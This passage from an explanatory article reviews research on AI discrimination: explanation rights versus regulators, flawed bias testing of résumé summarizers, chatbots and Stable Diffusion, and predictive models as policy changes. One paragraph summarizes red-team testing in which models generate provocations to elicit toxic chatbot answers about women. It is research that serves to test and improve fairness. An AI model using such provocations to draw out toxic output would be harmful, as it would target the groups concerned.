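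They prefer regulators for two main reasons. First, people often misunderstand even simple disclosures, a point they support with Gillis's earlier research. Second, one applicant's refusal cannot show whether a lender discriminates, because that requires comparing many applicants. A 1975 law made such comparisons possible by requiring American mortgage lenders to disclose applications and their results, which made discrimination claims easier to win. The GDPR's impact assessments, in which firms examine a system's design and use, already provide a suitable mechanism. These assessments can cover decisions in which a person has a real say, which fall outside the right to explanation.

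They also worry that explanations can let companies avoid harder questions. For example, Facebook could build a tool that showed users how their News Feed would change if they were older or lived in another state. This might satisfy many users, even though the company would not have defended ranking posts by engagement. Hadfield separately argues in *Explanation and justification* that "justifiable AI," whose decisions can be defended under a society's rules and norms, would serve people better than explainable AI.

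The right to an explanation could still help an applicant spot an error that an agency studying thousands of loans would probably miss, such as the lender confusing her file with someone else's. An explanation also respects her interest in understanding a decision that affects her life. Much of the evidence against disclosure concerns information about products, and someone who has just been refused a loan has more reason to read two sentences about why. Agencies' priorities also change, as they did when the federal government retreated from disparate impact in 2026. Gillis and Simons accept that explanations are valuable when they help an institution justify itself. Their argument for putting regulators first is strong for discrimination but weaker for mistakes about one person.

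### Testing generative AI

Generative AI produces text or images, so a regulator often has no refusals to count or prices to compare. If a language model chooses which job applicants to interview, the disparate impact doctrine applies much as it does to any other selection method. If the model only summarizes résumés for a manager, the employer is still responsible for who gets an interview, but a developer testing the summaries has no selection rate to examine. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), by Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues including Gillis, uses four case studies to show how tests can miss discrimination.

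For the first, they had GPT-4o write 250 résumés, without names or information about race, for a social work job. They made four copies of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Five small language models summarized the résumés. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference version, and used another language model to simulate the hiring manager.

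Every model's average ROUGE scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of one another. Llama-2-7B had the highest score overall, so a developer could reasonably have picked it and reported that it was fair. But when given Llama-2-7B's summaries, the simulated manager selected white applicants at a 5 percent higher rate than Black or Hispanic applicants with identical résumés. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap between groups was under 2 percent. When Llama-2-7B summarized résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterward, the manager showed much less bias, which suggests that most of the bias came from the summaries.

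One pair of summaries from another model, Qwen-2, shows how ROUGE can mislead. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" scored better than the one for "John Harris," 0.42 against 0.33, but was about a quarter shorter and less positive in tone. The manager interviewed only Harris. The researchers then compared the models on tone, length and words suggesting emotional intelligence or reliability. Gemma-2-2B was fairer than Llama-2-7B on every measure, and using those measures might have identified it as a less discriminatory alternative.

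The second study concerned red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into bad behavior. Developers often use a language model to write the provocations. The researchers had seven models each write 1,000 question templates, inserted the word "women" into them, and measured how often four chatbots gave toxic answers. Llama3-8B looked the most vulnerable across all the results, but the least biased of the four when Mistral-7B wrote the questions. A company that tested only with Mistral-7B could have released the worst chatbot based on that result.

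The third study placed similar attacks, this time about gay people, after zero, one, three or five earlier exchanges about math problems or health. Gemma-2-2B appeared more discriminatory than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the attack came first, but consistently less discriminatory when it came later in a conversation. The pattern also varied with the subject of the earlier exchanges and with the model that wrote the attacks, so adding a few exchanges to a standard test would not solve the problem.

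In the fourth, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, for pictures of white, Asian, Latina and Black women. They varied its guidance scale, a setting that users can change and that affects how closely images resemble familiar ones. At the lowest setting, 3, an automatic classifier found similar levels of sexualized content for all four groups. A developer who tested only that setting would have missed the disparity that appeared from 7 upward, where the scores for Latina women were far higher and the others barely changed.

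All four are opportunities for d-hacking, because a developer can choose the measure, the attacker, the length of the conversation or the settings, and may choose badly without meaning to. The case studies used a simulated hiring manager and language models that were small even by 2024 standards, so they don't establish how common such failures are. But they show that a rule that only requires "testing" leaves too much to the developer. Much of the American guidance that the researchers criticized for this is no longer in force, including a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

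It is also unclear who should do the testing when one company builds a system, another uses it and a user changes the settings. American discrimination law has traditionally focused on the company making the decision. But a federal judge let a proposed class action proceed against Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, because its tools could be doing an employer's work. The EU's AI Act places duties on both developers and the companies that deploy their systems. Zollo and colleagues suggest that researchers design tests in which developers, deployers and users each have a role, and find ways to combine the results.

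### Predictions as changes in policy

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. The working paper grew out of a five-day workshop in Banff, Canada, and lists 35 authors, including Gillis. The authors argue that an institution changes its policy when it adopts a predictive model, and should judge that change by what happens to people afterward. This requires tracing how predictions affect decisions and how those decisions affect outcomes, such as whether a student graduates or a patient recovers.

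A model's accuracy in development is a poor guide to those effects. A six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University found that a data-driven advising program raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. But an observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which students would drop out suggested little or no benefit. A widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening condition, missed 67 percent of cases in an outside evaluation, even though it issued alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Staff may also disregard a model's recommendations. In one large trial, randomly chosen caseworkers received recommendations about which employment program would most help each jobseeker but largely ignored them.

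Liu and colleagues also ask what an institution would do without the model. It might rely on simple eligibility rules or an official's judgment, and either could be more biased than the model. Gillis applies similar reasoning to credit when she proposes comparing new pricing rules with traditional ones. The comparison is difficult when several things change at once. Pretrial detention fell sharply in New Jersey after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessments for defendants, but Liu and colleagues caution that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from wider criminal justice reforms. A bank that introduced a new model while also changing its loan products or retraining its officers would have the same trouble telling which change had narrowed a racial gap.
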